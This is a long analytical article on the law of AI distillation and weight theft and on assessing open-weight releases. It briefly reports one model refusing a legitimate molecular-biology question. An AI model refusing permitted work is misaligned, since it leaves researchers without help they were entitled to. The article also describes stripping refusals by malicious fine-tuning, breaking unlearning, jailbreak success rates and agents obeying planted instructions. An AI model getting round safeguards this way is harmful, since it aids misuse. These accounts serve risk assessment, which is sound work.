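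Even a lab that accepted the terms has defences, because federal copyright law overrides some state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. Henderson and Lemley warn that courts in some parts of the US will not enforce a contract term against copying material that copyright does not protect. Other courts have been more willing to enforce such terms. legallayer's *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?* cites *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, which upheld a licence restricting the use of data that copyright alone would not have protected, and *Bowers v. Baystate*, which upheld a contractual ban on reverse engineering. The result could therefore depend on where the developer sues.

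Henderson and Lemley think a ban on building competing models is even harder to enforce than a ban on harmful uses, because it may also conflict with antitrust law. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies now share information about distillers. A defendant might use this to argue that they are cooperating to keep rivals out. The companies could answer that they are only helping each other detect fraud.

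The lab might also deny that it trained on the answers. Elon Musk admitted in court in 2026 that his company xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, and said it was standard practice to use other AIs to validate one's own. Tishler notes that validation can look a lot like distillation, so if the terms forbid only training, account records may not be enough to prove a breach.

The usual remedy for breaking a developer's terms is compensation for its loss, and a court might also forbid further use. But the developer can't easily prove its loss without knowing how good the lab's model would have been otherwise. When Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2024, no model developer had tried to enforce such terms beyond suspending some accounts.

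### Copyright in a model's answers

A copyright claimant must own a protected work and show that the defendant copied original expression from it. Distillation involves a lot of copying, since the distilling lab saves the model's answers and trains on them. Ownership is harder to show because US copyright requires a human author, and Henderson and Lemley conclude that developers probably can't own what their models generate. Several developers' terms also disclaim any rights in the output or assign them to the user, so a taker with an account could argue that it owns any rights in the answers.

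The developer also cannot claim copyright in the model's way of solving problems. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* explains that copyright protects expression but not ideas, systems or methods. A developer would have a better claim to text its employees wrote, such as a model's hidden instructions, if the model repeated it word for word, but such text is unlikely to make up much of a training set.

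*Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* is the ruling most likely to come up in such a case. The federal appeals court for the Third Circuit decided it on 29 September 2026. ROSS was a start-up that wanted to answer plain-language legal questions with passages from court opinions. Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025) says that ROSS first asked to license content from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database, but Thomson Reuters refused.

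ROSS then hired a contractor, LegalEase, which produced about 25,000 training memos. Each memo paired a legal question with four to six passages from court opinions, graded by how well they answered it. LegalEase's writers based many of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes, short summaries of legal points written by its editors. The trial judge found that ROSS had infringed the copyright in 2,243 of the headnotes.

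In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, the Third Circuit agreed that Thomson Reuters could own the headnotes and that ROSS's copying was not fair use, the defence that allows some copying without permission. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), writing for the court, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". US courts weigh four factors to decide fair use, and *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the court applied them.

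- **Purpose.** Westlaw used the headnotes to help people find law, and ROSS used them to build a tool that helps people find law. It made little difference that ROSS's customers never saw them.
- **Nature of the work.** The headnotes were published and largely factual, which slightly favoured ROSS.
- **Amount.** ROSS said it had used only 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. The court replied that it could have written its questions from ten million free court opinions, and that convenience does not justify copying.
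- **Market.** ROSS was building a substitute for Westlaw.

Much of this reasoning would count against a distiller. A lab that trains on Claude's coding answers to sell a rival coding model has a similar purpose and the same market, and it could not defend itself by arguing that its customers never see the answers. But a court needs to consider fair use only if the claimant owns a copyright in the copied text. The accused labs may never need that defence, because they copied text generated by a model, which may not be protected by copyright as the sentences ROSS copied from human editors were.

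ROSS's system generated no new text, and the court emphasised that the case did not concern generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. The decision is binding in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands, but not in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies protection when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways.

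The court also did not decide whether the buyer of training data is liable for its supplier's copying, because ROSS did not contest that point on appeal. Thomson Reuters had sued for interference with contract as well, but the appeal covered only copyright.

### Trade secrets and automated querying

AI companies are turning to trade-secret suits partly because other intellectual property law gives them little protection, according to Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*. A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and can't readily work it out, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The owner must also show misappropriation, which usually means that someone acquired the secret by improper means or used it knowing that someone else had acquired it that way.

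Tishler thinks closed weights and training methods easily qualify as secrets. It is more doubtful that answers sold to the public do. *You wouldn't steal a car or clone Claude*, which discusses European law, calls it a stretch to treat answers as secret when thousands of users can get them. Supporters of the claim therefore define the secret as everything the model has learned, taken as a whole, which customers can use but the developer never hands over.

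The best defence is reverse engineering, meaning taking apart a lawfully acquired product to learn how it works. US law treats this as a proper way to discover a trade secret. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive also allows some reverse engineering unless a contract forbids it. A lab that paid for access to a model and studied its answers can argue that it only reverse-engineered the model.

The closest US precedent is *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020). The defendants used a bot to collect more than 43 million quotes from a public insurance website in four days. Anyone could look up a single quote, but the appeals court held that this did not automatically make it proper to collect millions. The bot had collected far more than any person could, which the court said might well count as improper means.

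Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges are about three and a half times as many, spread over three months. But the cases differ in two ways. The bot copied pieces of Compulife's existing database, whereas Claude composes each answer on request and never reveals its weights. Compulife also ran its website for human visitors, while developers sell API access so that customers' software can send queries automatically. High volume alone is therefore weaker evidence of improper means against an API customer.

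The developer's case improves if the lab also broke terms it had accepted or evaded access controls. legallayer argues that a knowing breach of a ban on distillation defeats the reverse-engineering defence, and that getting around access controls is improper means. In Kobre & Kim's *Michael Ng featured in IAM Magazine on AI Distillation* (2026), the litigator Michael Ng also says developers are "not powerless" when their outputs are widely available. Tishler considers the effect of the terms an open question. By contrast, Patently-O's *OpenEvidence v. Pathway* (2025), about a suit over AI reverse engineering, cites a law student's argument that models are too vulnerable to extraction for anyone to really own them.

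Hidden reasoning traces may support the best trade-secret claim in the current disputes. If OpenAI can prove that people working for Moonshot got around its encryption, it can show that it kept the traces from customers and that those people deliberately bypassed the protection. Moonshot could still argue that sending prompts to a public service is reverse engineering, but it would have more difficulty arguing that the reasoning was public.

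The claimant also has to connect the secret to the defendant. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that a federal judge dismissed xAI's suit because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from former xAI employees. The judge did not let xAI amend its complaint again. A developer suing over distillation could use its account records to show what left its servers, but would still need evidence that the defendant's management knew of the distillation.

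A successful claimant can recover its losses and the defendant's unjust gains, or a reasonable royalty instead. Courts can increase the award for wilful and malicious conduct and order the defendant to stop using the secret. A developer may try to measure the gain by the development costs the lab avoided, but headline figures are not a reliable measure of those costs. Tishler contrasts more than $2 billion reportedly spent on developing GPT-5 with about $6 million of computing for DeepSeek's R1. The smaller figure covers only the marginal computing used for training, and R1 came out months before GPT-5.

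### Publication and later users

Publishing stolen weights exposes the trade secret. The owner can still sue the thief, but someone who downloads the file weeks later can argue that there is no secret left to protect. A California appeals court accepted a similar argument in *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004). It lifted an order against a man who had reposted a program for unlocking DVDs, because copies had already spread across the internet.

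Publishing a distilled student leaves the teacher's weights secret, because the student has its own. The teacher's developer would instead have to argue that the student's weights contain or reveal what the teacher had learned, and no court has accepted that theory. If one did, publication would also raise the question of whether that knowledge was still secret.

US trade-secret law can hold later users liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that the secret was misappropriated. Tishler imagines a start-up that builds on an open model without knowing that the model's makers distilled it in breach of another company's terms. Courts developed the rules on innocent acquirers for secrets passed between identifiable people and companies, and Tishler finds it unclear how those rules apply to weights that anyone can download.

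A start-up that adopts Kimi K3 today can easily find out that the White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Fable. Unproven accusations, some of them from competitors, may not be enough to give the start-up "reason to know", but a court judgment against Moonshot probably would be. The start-up still has good defences, because it never accepted Anthropic's terms and the weights it downloaded may contain no secret. A business that builds on a disputed model should record where it got the model and what the public evidence showed at the time.

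### False names, stolen cards and stolen keys

Computer-access and fraud claims concern how the taker got in, so they would stand even if the taker deleted every answer without reading it. The main US access law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers anyone who intentionally gets into a computer without authorisation, or into parts of it that are off limits to them, and obtains information. A company suing under the Act usually has to show at least $5,000 of loss within a year, which can include the cost of investigating.

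Breaking the terms of service is probably not enough to violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people do not violate the Act by misusing information they are entitled to access. A lab with a working account can argue that Anthropic gave it access, even if it then used the answers in a forbidden way. Henderson and Lemley therefore expect the Act to give developers limited help. They say the same of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, whose rules against breaking digital locks protect copyrighted works.

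The legal case is much stronger if the taker used a stolen API key. The key is a code that identifies a paying customer, so a thief who uses it gains access through permission given to someone else. The customer may also have a claim, since the developer will bill them for the thief's queries.

Returning after a ban can also count as unauthorised access. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court found a violation after a company kept accessing Facebook even though Facebook had told it in writing to stop and blocked its network addresses. Alibaba's conduct was similar if, as Anthropic claims, it switched to a second pool of accounts when Anthropic banned the first. Alibaba could reply that each new account was valid until Anthropic closed it, but that is less convincing if Alibaba knew that Anthropic had barred the company itself.

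Civil fraud requires a false statement that the speaker knew to be false and the victim relied on, causing a loss. A false name or location satisfies the first part, and Anthropic relied on it if it would have refused the account had it known the truth. The lab's best defense is that it paid full price and caused Anthropic no loss. Anthropic could claim as losses what it spent on investigating, or any discounts it gave. Only prosecutors can charge wire fraud, a crime that covers schemes to obtain money or property by deception over electronic networks.

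Someone who pays for an account with a stolen card defrauds the cardholder, the bank or the developer. But that person may be a reseller, so to hold a lab responsible, the accuser must show that the lab took part in the theft or knew about it. An accuser who calls an account "fraudulent" may mean only that someone opened it under a false identity, so investigators should ask how the account holder paid.

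Using a false identity can also hurt a taker in other claims. According to Brinsa, a footnote in the ROSS opinion describes one employee who posed as a solo lawyer to ask about a Westlaw account and another who used a student account while hiding where he worked. The court said this counted against ROSS if good faith matters at all in fair use.

### Stolen weights

An original developer has its strongest claims when someone copies the weight files. Unpublished weights easily qualify as a trade secret, and stealing a trade secret can be a federal crime. The reverse-engineering defence fails because the thief took the secret itself. An outside intruder violates computer-access law, and an employee who leaks the files has almost certainly broken a confidentiality agreement. Copying is also easier to prove, because the developer can compare the released files with its own.

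Henderson and Lemley suggest that even here, courts might treat weights as purely functional and therefore outside copyright. Without copyright, a developer would have no basis for a takedown notice, which is the quickest way to get a file removed from a website.

Liability also depends on whether the leak was deliberate. Xu and colleagues say that in the 2024 Mistral case, an employee of the partner company released the model inadvertently. An accidental leak may still breach the partner's contract with Mistral, but it would be harder to call it theft. People who downloaded the file would be liable only if they knew, or should have known, that it was a secret.

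### Remedies that fail after publication

A court can order the taker to stop offering a model, close its paid service and delete its copies. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo app Everalbum to delete face-recognition models that it had trained on users' pictures without proper consent. Everalbum controlled those models, but once a model is published, strangers around the world hold copies. An order to delete it would stop the taker's own use and leave those copies in circulation.

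Copyright law may not support a deletion order. US courts can order the destruction of infringing copies, but a model trained on a work is not necessarily a copy of it. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites a 2025 English ruling that Stability AI's image model was not itself an infringing copy of Getty's pictures. It also cites a German decision that song lyrics reproduced in a model's outputs infringed copyright. The owner of the lyrics could seek an order against those outputs without having the whole model destroyed.

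Money remains the most useful remedy after publication, if the claimant can collect it. Being based abroad does not fully protect a defendant. In 2024, a US appeals court allowed Motorola's trade-secret damages against the Chinese radio maker Hytera to include profits from sales outside the US, because Hytera had marketed the products in the US. The court must still have power over the defendant, and a judgment is worth little if the defendant has no assets in countries that will enforce it. An order against the paid version of a model could also cost its developer a great deal of revenue, even though the free copies would remain available.

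If a developer wants to keep its model's abilities from becoming public, a court order before release is therefore far more useful than a judgment afterwards. But the developer would have to identify the taker and persuade a judge while the taker's model was still in training. Anthropic says it detected MiniMax's campaign at that stage, but it often won't know what a lab is about to publish.

### The charge of double standards

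Many critics find it hypocritical for AI developers to complain about distillation. Lichtenberg notes that Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had downloaded books from pirate libraries, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. In August 2026, units of Sony Music and Warner Music sued the company, according to Axios' *Sony, Warner sue Anthropic, alleging "blatant theft" of intellectual property* (2026). Henderson and Lemley make a similar point about the whole industry, which trained its models largely on other people's material and now wants to stop competitors from doing the same.

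Developers can reply that they object to the deception rather than the learning. Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate method and bases its accusation partly on false accounts and evasion of its regional restrictions. This is consistent with AI companies' defence against authors, which is that training on books can be fair use. Two California judges accepted in 2025 that it can be, while Anthropic's settlement concerned how it had obtained its copies. If the objection is to how material was obtained, Anthropic's use of pirated books and the accused labs' use of false accounts are both open to criticism, whether or not the training itself was acceptable.

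This reply justifies the fraud and access claims, but not a ban on training by honest customers. A lab that gave its real name and paid its bills would still break OpenAI's terms by building an imitation model. A developer can argue that its customers agreed to the ban, while most authors whose work it used had no contract with it. That argument is weaker where a website's terms prohibited scraping, and Anthropic has faced a case over scraping Reddit. Henderson and Lemley add a reason to refuse enforcement that doesn't depend on hypocrisy: these bans restrict competition and give developers something like a copyright in material the law leaves free.

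Hypocrisy is not generally a defence in court. A judge may refuse to grant an order to a claimant that behaved badly in the same matter, but a developer's disputes with authors would usually be a separate matter. The charge of hypocrisy may still help explain why developers haven't sued. An AI company that used the ROSS ruling against a distiller would be endorsing an argument that publishers could use against its own training. A lawsuit would also let the defendant demand the company's internal records, possibly including evidence of whose outputs it had trained on.

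### Claims if the weights are never published

A taker that keeps its model private can still face most of these claims, and the original developer is more likely to get an effective court order than after publication. The table compares the claims with and without publication, assuming the developer can prove the facts.

| Claim | If the weights are never published | What publication changes |
|---|---|---|
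| Contract, against the account holder | Survives, subject to the defences on copyright and competition | May increase the loss |
| Interference with contract, against a buyer of transcripts | Survives if the buyer knowingly caused the breach | May increase the loss |
| Copyright in the model's answers | Weak, because the answers probably have no owner | Still weak |
| Trade secrets, after distillation | Survives but untested; strongest for hidden reasoning | May add a claim for disclosure, but makes secrecy harder to prove |
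| Trade secrets, after weight theft | Strong, and a court order may still preserve the secret | Damages remain, but the secret may be lost |
| Computer access | Survives, especially for stolen keys, intrusion or return after a ban | Nothing |
| Fraud | Survives if the taker or its agent lied or used stolen payment details | Nothing, apart from possible further loss |
| Trade secrets, against members of the public who use the weights | Does not arise | Possible against users who knew or should have known; weak against others |

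## Judging the decision to publish the weights

A court could rule that a developer took another company's outputs unlawfully without considering whether the weights the developer published were dangerous. To judge the publication, an assessor should first treat the model as if its developer had taken nothing. The assessor measures the model's dangerous abilities, measures them again after fine-tuning the safeguards away, compares the results with models already available, weighs the benefits, and decides how widely to release the weights. The assessor should consider how extraction, distillation or theft changes the judgment only after completing these steps.

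### Testing the model without its safeguards

Most assessments focus on how a model could help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. Testers can't let a model carry out a real attack, so they use substitute tasks, such as finding the mistake in a laboratory protocol or breaking into a simulated network.

Testing only the published version of a model can be badly misleading. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained it to comply and trained it further in biology, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%.

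Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report that result in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They tested gpt-oss for OpenAI before its release. Their method, malicious fine-tuning, is the best worked example of this step.

1. **Define the attacker.** They assumed a skilled team with good training software and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch.
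2. **Remove the refusals.** They used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general abilities.
3. **Train for harm.** For biology, they trained the model to use a web browser and gave it specialist data, including protocols into which another model had inserted errors. For hacking, it practised on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text.
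4. **Compare.** They ran the same tests on o3, a closed OpenAI model. For biology, they also compared gpt-oss with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

OpenAI calls its threshold for concern "High". A model reaches it in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, towards creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below that level.

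The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge and did worse on OpenAI's other biology tests. On four tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1-0528 with a browser. Malicious fine-tuning made little difference to hacking performance. The original model had never refused those tasks, and its failures came mostly from managing time and using tools poorly. No version got through the simulated networks without hints.

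Wallace and colleagues also estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of the professional-level hacking challenges. Someone privately searching open-source code for flaws could make that many attempts, but an intruder on a live system would probably be noticed. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either area.

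The study's training sets were small, so a better-prepared attacker might get more out of the model. Some of the tests also had little room left to tell models apart. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the best open and closed models all scored within five points of the estimate for human experts on tacit knowledge. OpenAI was also judging its own release, although it published enough detail for others to criticise the method.

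An assessor should also check whether any safeguard survives fine-tuning. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and Zhipu (Z.ai), reports that researchers broke leading methods for "unlearning" dangerous knowledge by fine-tuning models on as few as ten unrelated examples. It describes filtering dangerous material out of the original training data as among the most durable defences. However, *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that filtering worked well in open protein models but did not necessarily survive fine-tuning. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues found no substantial effect on the model's biology scores.

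Once one capable team removes a safeguard and uploads the altered model, people with no technical skill can download it. The difficulty of removing the safeguard therefore matters less than whether anyone with the skill has a reason to do it.

### Marginal risk

A model with a dangerous ability may add little risk if people can already download one that is just as capable. The comparison has to be between altered models, since those are what an attacker would use. If *c*\* is a model's score after someone has done their best to fine-tune it for the harmful task, the marginal ability is

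$$M = c^*_{\text{new}} - \max\big(c^*_{\text{existing}}\big)$$

Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned only gpt-oss, not its open competitors, so they probably overstated its marginal risk. Suppose a new model scores 66 after malicious fine-tuning, and the best existing open model scores 60 as published but would score 64 after fine-tuning. Comparing the new model with the published one gives a difference of 6 points, when the real difference is 2. Wallace and colleagues still found that on most biology tests another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss.

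When every developer judges its release only by marginal risk, small increases can add up. If each release may exceed the best open model by 3 points, ten acceptable releases in a row can add 30. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend considering absolute risk too. In practice, that means setting a level of ability that no open model may exceed, even if it improves only slightly on the previous one.

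Closed models are also an imperfect baseline, because their developers can watch for misuse and withdraw them. An open model that only matches a closed one therefore still adds risk, and how much depends partly on how long defenders had to prepare. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, put leading open models 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier in hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Open models can also be much cheaper to run. One long attack simulation cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did not get as far.

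### What government evaluators found

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested several generations of DeepSeek and Kimi models. It tested Kimi K3 jointly with AISI.

| Model and date of report | Test | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528, September 2025 | Malicious requests answered when the tester used a common jailbreak (wording designed to get round refusals) | 94% | US models: 8% |
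| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | CVE-Bench (exploiting known software flaws) | 50.5% | gpt-oss: 42.2%; GPT-5: 65.6% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | Cybench (hacking challenges) | 40.0% | gpt-oss: 49.5%; GPT-5: 73.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | Difficult hacking challenges | 32% | GPT-5.5: 71% |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Building attacks on a browser component | 32% | GLM-5.2: 24% |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Average progress through a 32-step network attack | Step 17 | GLM-5.2: step 11; best US models: step 28.5 |

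The R1-0528 result matters most to a business that runs the model without modifying it. CAISI also found that software agents built on the model were 12 times as likely as agents built on leading US models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were processing. A determined attacker who has the weights doesn't need a jailbreak, so the 94% figure indicates how easily an ordinary user could misuse the model, but doesn't measure how much harm an expert could do.

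Kimi K2 Thinking shows how much an estimate of marginal risk can depend on the choice of test. In CAISI's results, it scored 8 points higher than gpt-oss on CVE-Bench but nearly 10 points lower on Cybench. An assessor who used only one of these tests could have reported an advance or none, depending on which they chose.

The choice of tests also affected how V4 Pro compared with leading US models. It appeared about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek chose to report, but about eight months behind on the set CAISI had fixed in advance. CAISI also works in a political setting, and its announcement of the 2025 results quoted the US commerce secretary as saying that "American AI dominates". Its measurements deserve more weight than that language, and committing to the tests beforehand is a good protection against choosing favourable ones.

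The joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, four days before Moonshot published the weights. K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the best closed models. The evaluators concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself once someone gave it a way in. The simulation had no active defenders, so a real network might be harder. In the 41 browser tasks, K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, which the most capable models did in about half of them. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the network attack or the browser tasks.

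The security firm Irregular ran its own copy of K3. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 was the first open-weight model the firm had tested to solve any of a set of multi-stage attack scenarios. At the end of 2025, no publicly evaluated model, open or closed, had solved one. K3 solved none of the tasks in Irregular's hardest set, which involves finding flaws in real software.

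K3 therefore advanced what open models could do in hacking but remained well behind the best closed ones. These tests probably understate the risk. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) acknowledges that CAISI tested no version of that model with its refusals removed, so its safeguard results are a lower bound on misuse. AISI says it made no special effort to draw out the full ability of the open models in its July comparison. It planned to test K3 again once the weights were public, but its blog listed no such results through October. The joint assessment did not cover biology.

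### Weighing the benefits

The US government broadly favours open weights. Its *2025 AI Action Plan* argues that they free start-ups from dependence on a closed provider, let businesses and governments use AI on data they can't send to a vendor, and are essential for academic research. It leaves the decision to publish "fundamentally up to the developer".

Open models can also answer legitimate questions that closed models refuse, although this willingness to answer is part of what worries the evaluators. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher asked several models about a chemical method used to remove human cells from clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. A molecular biologist gave 85% to the best answers from Kimi K3 and a DeepSeek model, and 75% to the answer from the older Claude Opus 5. One question marked by one expert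 isn't enough to rank the models, but it shows that refusals can hinder scientific work.

Part of the competitive benefit of publishing the weights goes to the developer. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that publishing K3's weights lets other companies serve the model on their own hardware, which helps a firm like Moonshot that is short of computing power. Customers also gain if several hosts compete on price. According to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*, cost and a wish for more control are driving business interest in open models.

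Benefits, like risks, should be judged by what the release adds to any good open models that already exist. Some benefits don't require publication. A hospital that needs a private model could get the weights under contract, and a university could study them under an access agreement. But without a public download, it is much harder to achieve broad competition among hosts or use by people whom no developer would think to approve.

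### Choosing how widely to release

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* sorts models into three risk zones. Developers can publish a model in full if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even after malicious fine-tuning. If the risk is tolerable only with precautions, they should restrict access or release the model in stages. If the model crosses a "red line" for severe harm, they should suspend the release. The framework sets the thresholds for these zones lower for open models than for closed ones of the same ability, because the developer can't add controls after release.

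Zhipu tried a staged release with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Zhipu delayed the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability and gave selected security partners access first. A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, believed this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. Zhipu also listed 2,436 vulnerabilities it had found in 269 open-source projects.

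The delay gave defenders a head start, but two weeks is very little time to fix that many flaws and get users to install the fixes. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts the delay with the policy of OpenAI and Anthropic, which permanently require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. The framework presents GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice, but Zhipu helped write the framework. A better test of a staged release is whether the developer said in advance which results would make it cancel the last stage, because otherwise the stages only postpone full publication.

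### What a tainted origin changes

A developer that trained on another model's answers may not know which abilities its model inherited. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, the chemical-weapons study discussed earlier, used 5,000 requests about harmless molecules, which the teacher's safeguards were not meant to block. Students gained more harmful ability from stronger teachers and from more data. Answers on more distant subjects, such as general science, helped much less. A lab that bought a mixed collection of transcripts might not notice that many of them were about chemistry.

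Honestly built models can also surprise their developers. Zhipu's model card for *GLM-5.3* says that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" as the company scaled up the later stages of training. But knowing which model a student learned from helps testers decide what to examine. If the teacher is strong in virology, testers should examine the student's virology even if the developer only wanted better code. The student may not inherit all of the teacher's abilities. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's relative weakness at building exploits.

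The student may also lack the original's safeguards. This matters most for ordinary users and businesses that run the model unchanged, since the worst-case test already assumes that an attacker has removed any safeguards.

Publication also makes the taken abilities impossible to withdraw. When the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June 2026, customers lost access to it until July. If K3 learned some of Fable's abilities, which remains unproven, no similar order could have withdrawn them after 27 July. The original developer may have kept its model closed so that it could respond to a newly discovered danger, and the releasing developer has overridden that decision.

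A given set of weights can cause the same harm whether or not it was built with permission. But building a model without permission is a reason to test it more widely and to trust the developer's assurances less.

### Two counterfactual tests

To help separate objections to the taking from objections to the release, a reader can ask whether the taking would be wrong if nobody had published the weights, and whether the release would be reckless if nobody had taken anything.

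There is little evidence that OpenAI wrongfully took anything to build gpt-oss. The lineage test that pointed to DeepSeek-R1 gave a highly uncertain result, and R1's licence expressly allows distillation, so OpenAI would have needed no further permission. Before the release, OpenAI tested the model's worst-case behaviour, compared it with models already available and found that releasing it would add only a small risk. Someone could disagree with the decision, but it was not reckless. The same release would have been much harder to defend if OpenAI had skipped those tests.

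**Kimi K3.** If Anthropic's account is right, Moonshot used thousands of fraudulent accounts and secretly sent its own customers' requests to another company. That would be wrong even if Moonshot had never released K3's weights. It is less clear whether the release was reckless. The published hacking results don't settle it, because they show a real advance over earlier open models but also show that far more capable closed models were already in use. The stronger criticism would be that Moonshot released the weights without finding out what a malicious team could do with the model. Judging that requires Moonshot's own test records, especially on biology.

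xAI launched Grok 4 in 2025 as a paid service without publishing its weights. If xAI's admitted distillation of OpenAI's models contributed to Grok 4 without OpenAI's permission, the breach is the same as it would be for an open model. The question of whether publication was reckless doesn't arise, because xAI could still add filters or withdraw the service. Anyone who objects to distillation only when the resulting model is open is objecting to open weights, and needs evidence about marginal risk to support that objection.

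Both answers can also be yes. The tests don't measure how serious each wrong is, but they keep evidence of one from being treated as evidence of the other.

### The provenance record

Most of the uncertainty about K3's origin would disappear if Moonshot could show what it trained the model on. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Scientific American that organisations should be cautious about models whose origins they can't fully examine. A developer that releases weights can answer that concern by keeping a record for every dataset that contains another model's output. The entries below are invented.

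| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Teacher | Model X, version 2.1, queried 3–20 March 2026 |
| Permission | Licence from X's owner, with a copy of the terms in force on those dates; competing models allowed |
| Supplier | Vendor Y, with the contract and Y's evidence that it had the right to sell the transcripts |
| Access | Accounts in the developer's legal name, with invoices |
| Filtering | 4,100 of 60,000 answers removed for virology or exploit code; filtering program kept |
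| Use | 2% of examples in the final stage of fine-tuning |
| Testing | Biology and hacking tests repeated on 14 April, after this data was added |

Version and date matter because terms change and an investigator may need to show that a teacher existed before the student's training ended. The supplier entry covers cases where the lab didn't query the teacher itself. For text collected from the web, the developer can't name every model whose answers it picked up, but it can record the collection dates, the sources and any attempt to filter out model-written text. It should also keep the data it rejected, or at least a list of it, since an accuser's logs may contain answers that were never used in training.

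The record is more convincing if the developer can show that it was written before any dispute. The developer can publish a hash of each dataset and its record, the same kind of short string that identifies a weight file, and later show an auditor the originals. This proves that the files existed when the hashes were published, without making the files public. It doesn't prove that the list of datasets is complete, and a developer that knowingly took another model's outputs has a reason to leave them out. To check for omissions, an auditor would have to compare the record with purchase receipts, network logs and the training programs.

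### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act makes part of this record compulsory for developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers for breaking them since 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began, such as DeepSeek-R1.

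| Duty | Does the open-source exemption remove it? |
|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators, including where the training data came from and how the developer obtained and filtered it | Yes |
| Give technical information to companies that build on the model | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | No |
| Publish a summary of the training content | No |

To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the weights and information on the model's design and use, under a free licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. The exemption removes the duty that comes closest to a full provenance record. The public summary still provides some of that information. Under the Commission's template, it covers whether the developer trained on AI-generated data, including through distillation, and which models on the market produced that data. The template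 doesn't require proof that the owners of those models agreed.

The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must keep all the documentation even if the weights are free. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* summarises their additional duties as evaluating the model, running adversarial tests, reporting serious incidents and maintaining cybersecurity.

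Kimi K3 probably falls outside the exemption on both grounds. A common estimate of training operations is six times the number of parameters active at each step, multiplied by the number of tokens in the training data. Irregular gives K3's active parameters as 104 billion, so it would pass the threshold at about

$$\frac{10^{25}}{6 \times 1.04 \times 10^{11}} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{13}$$

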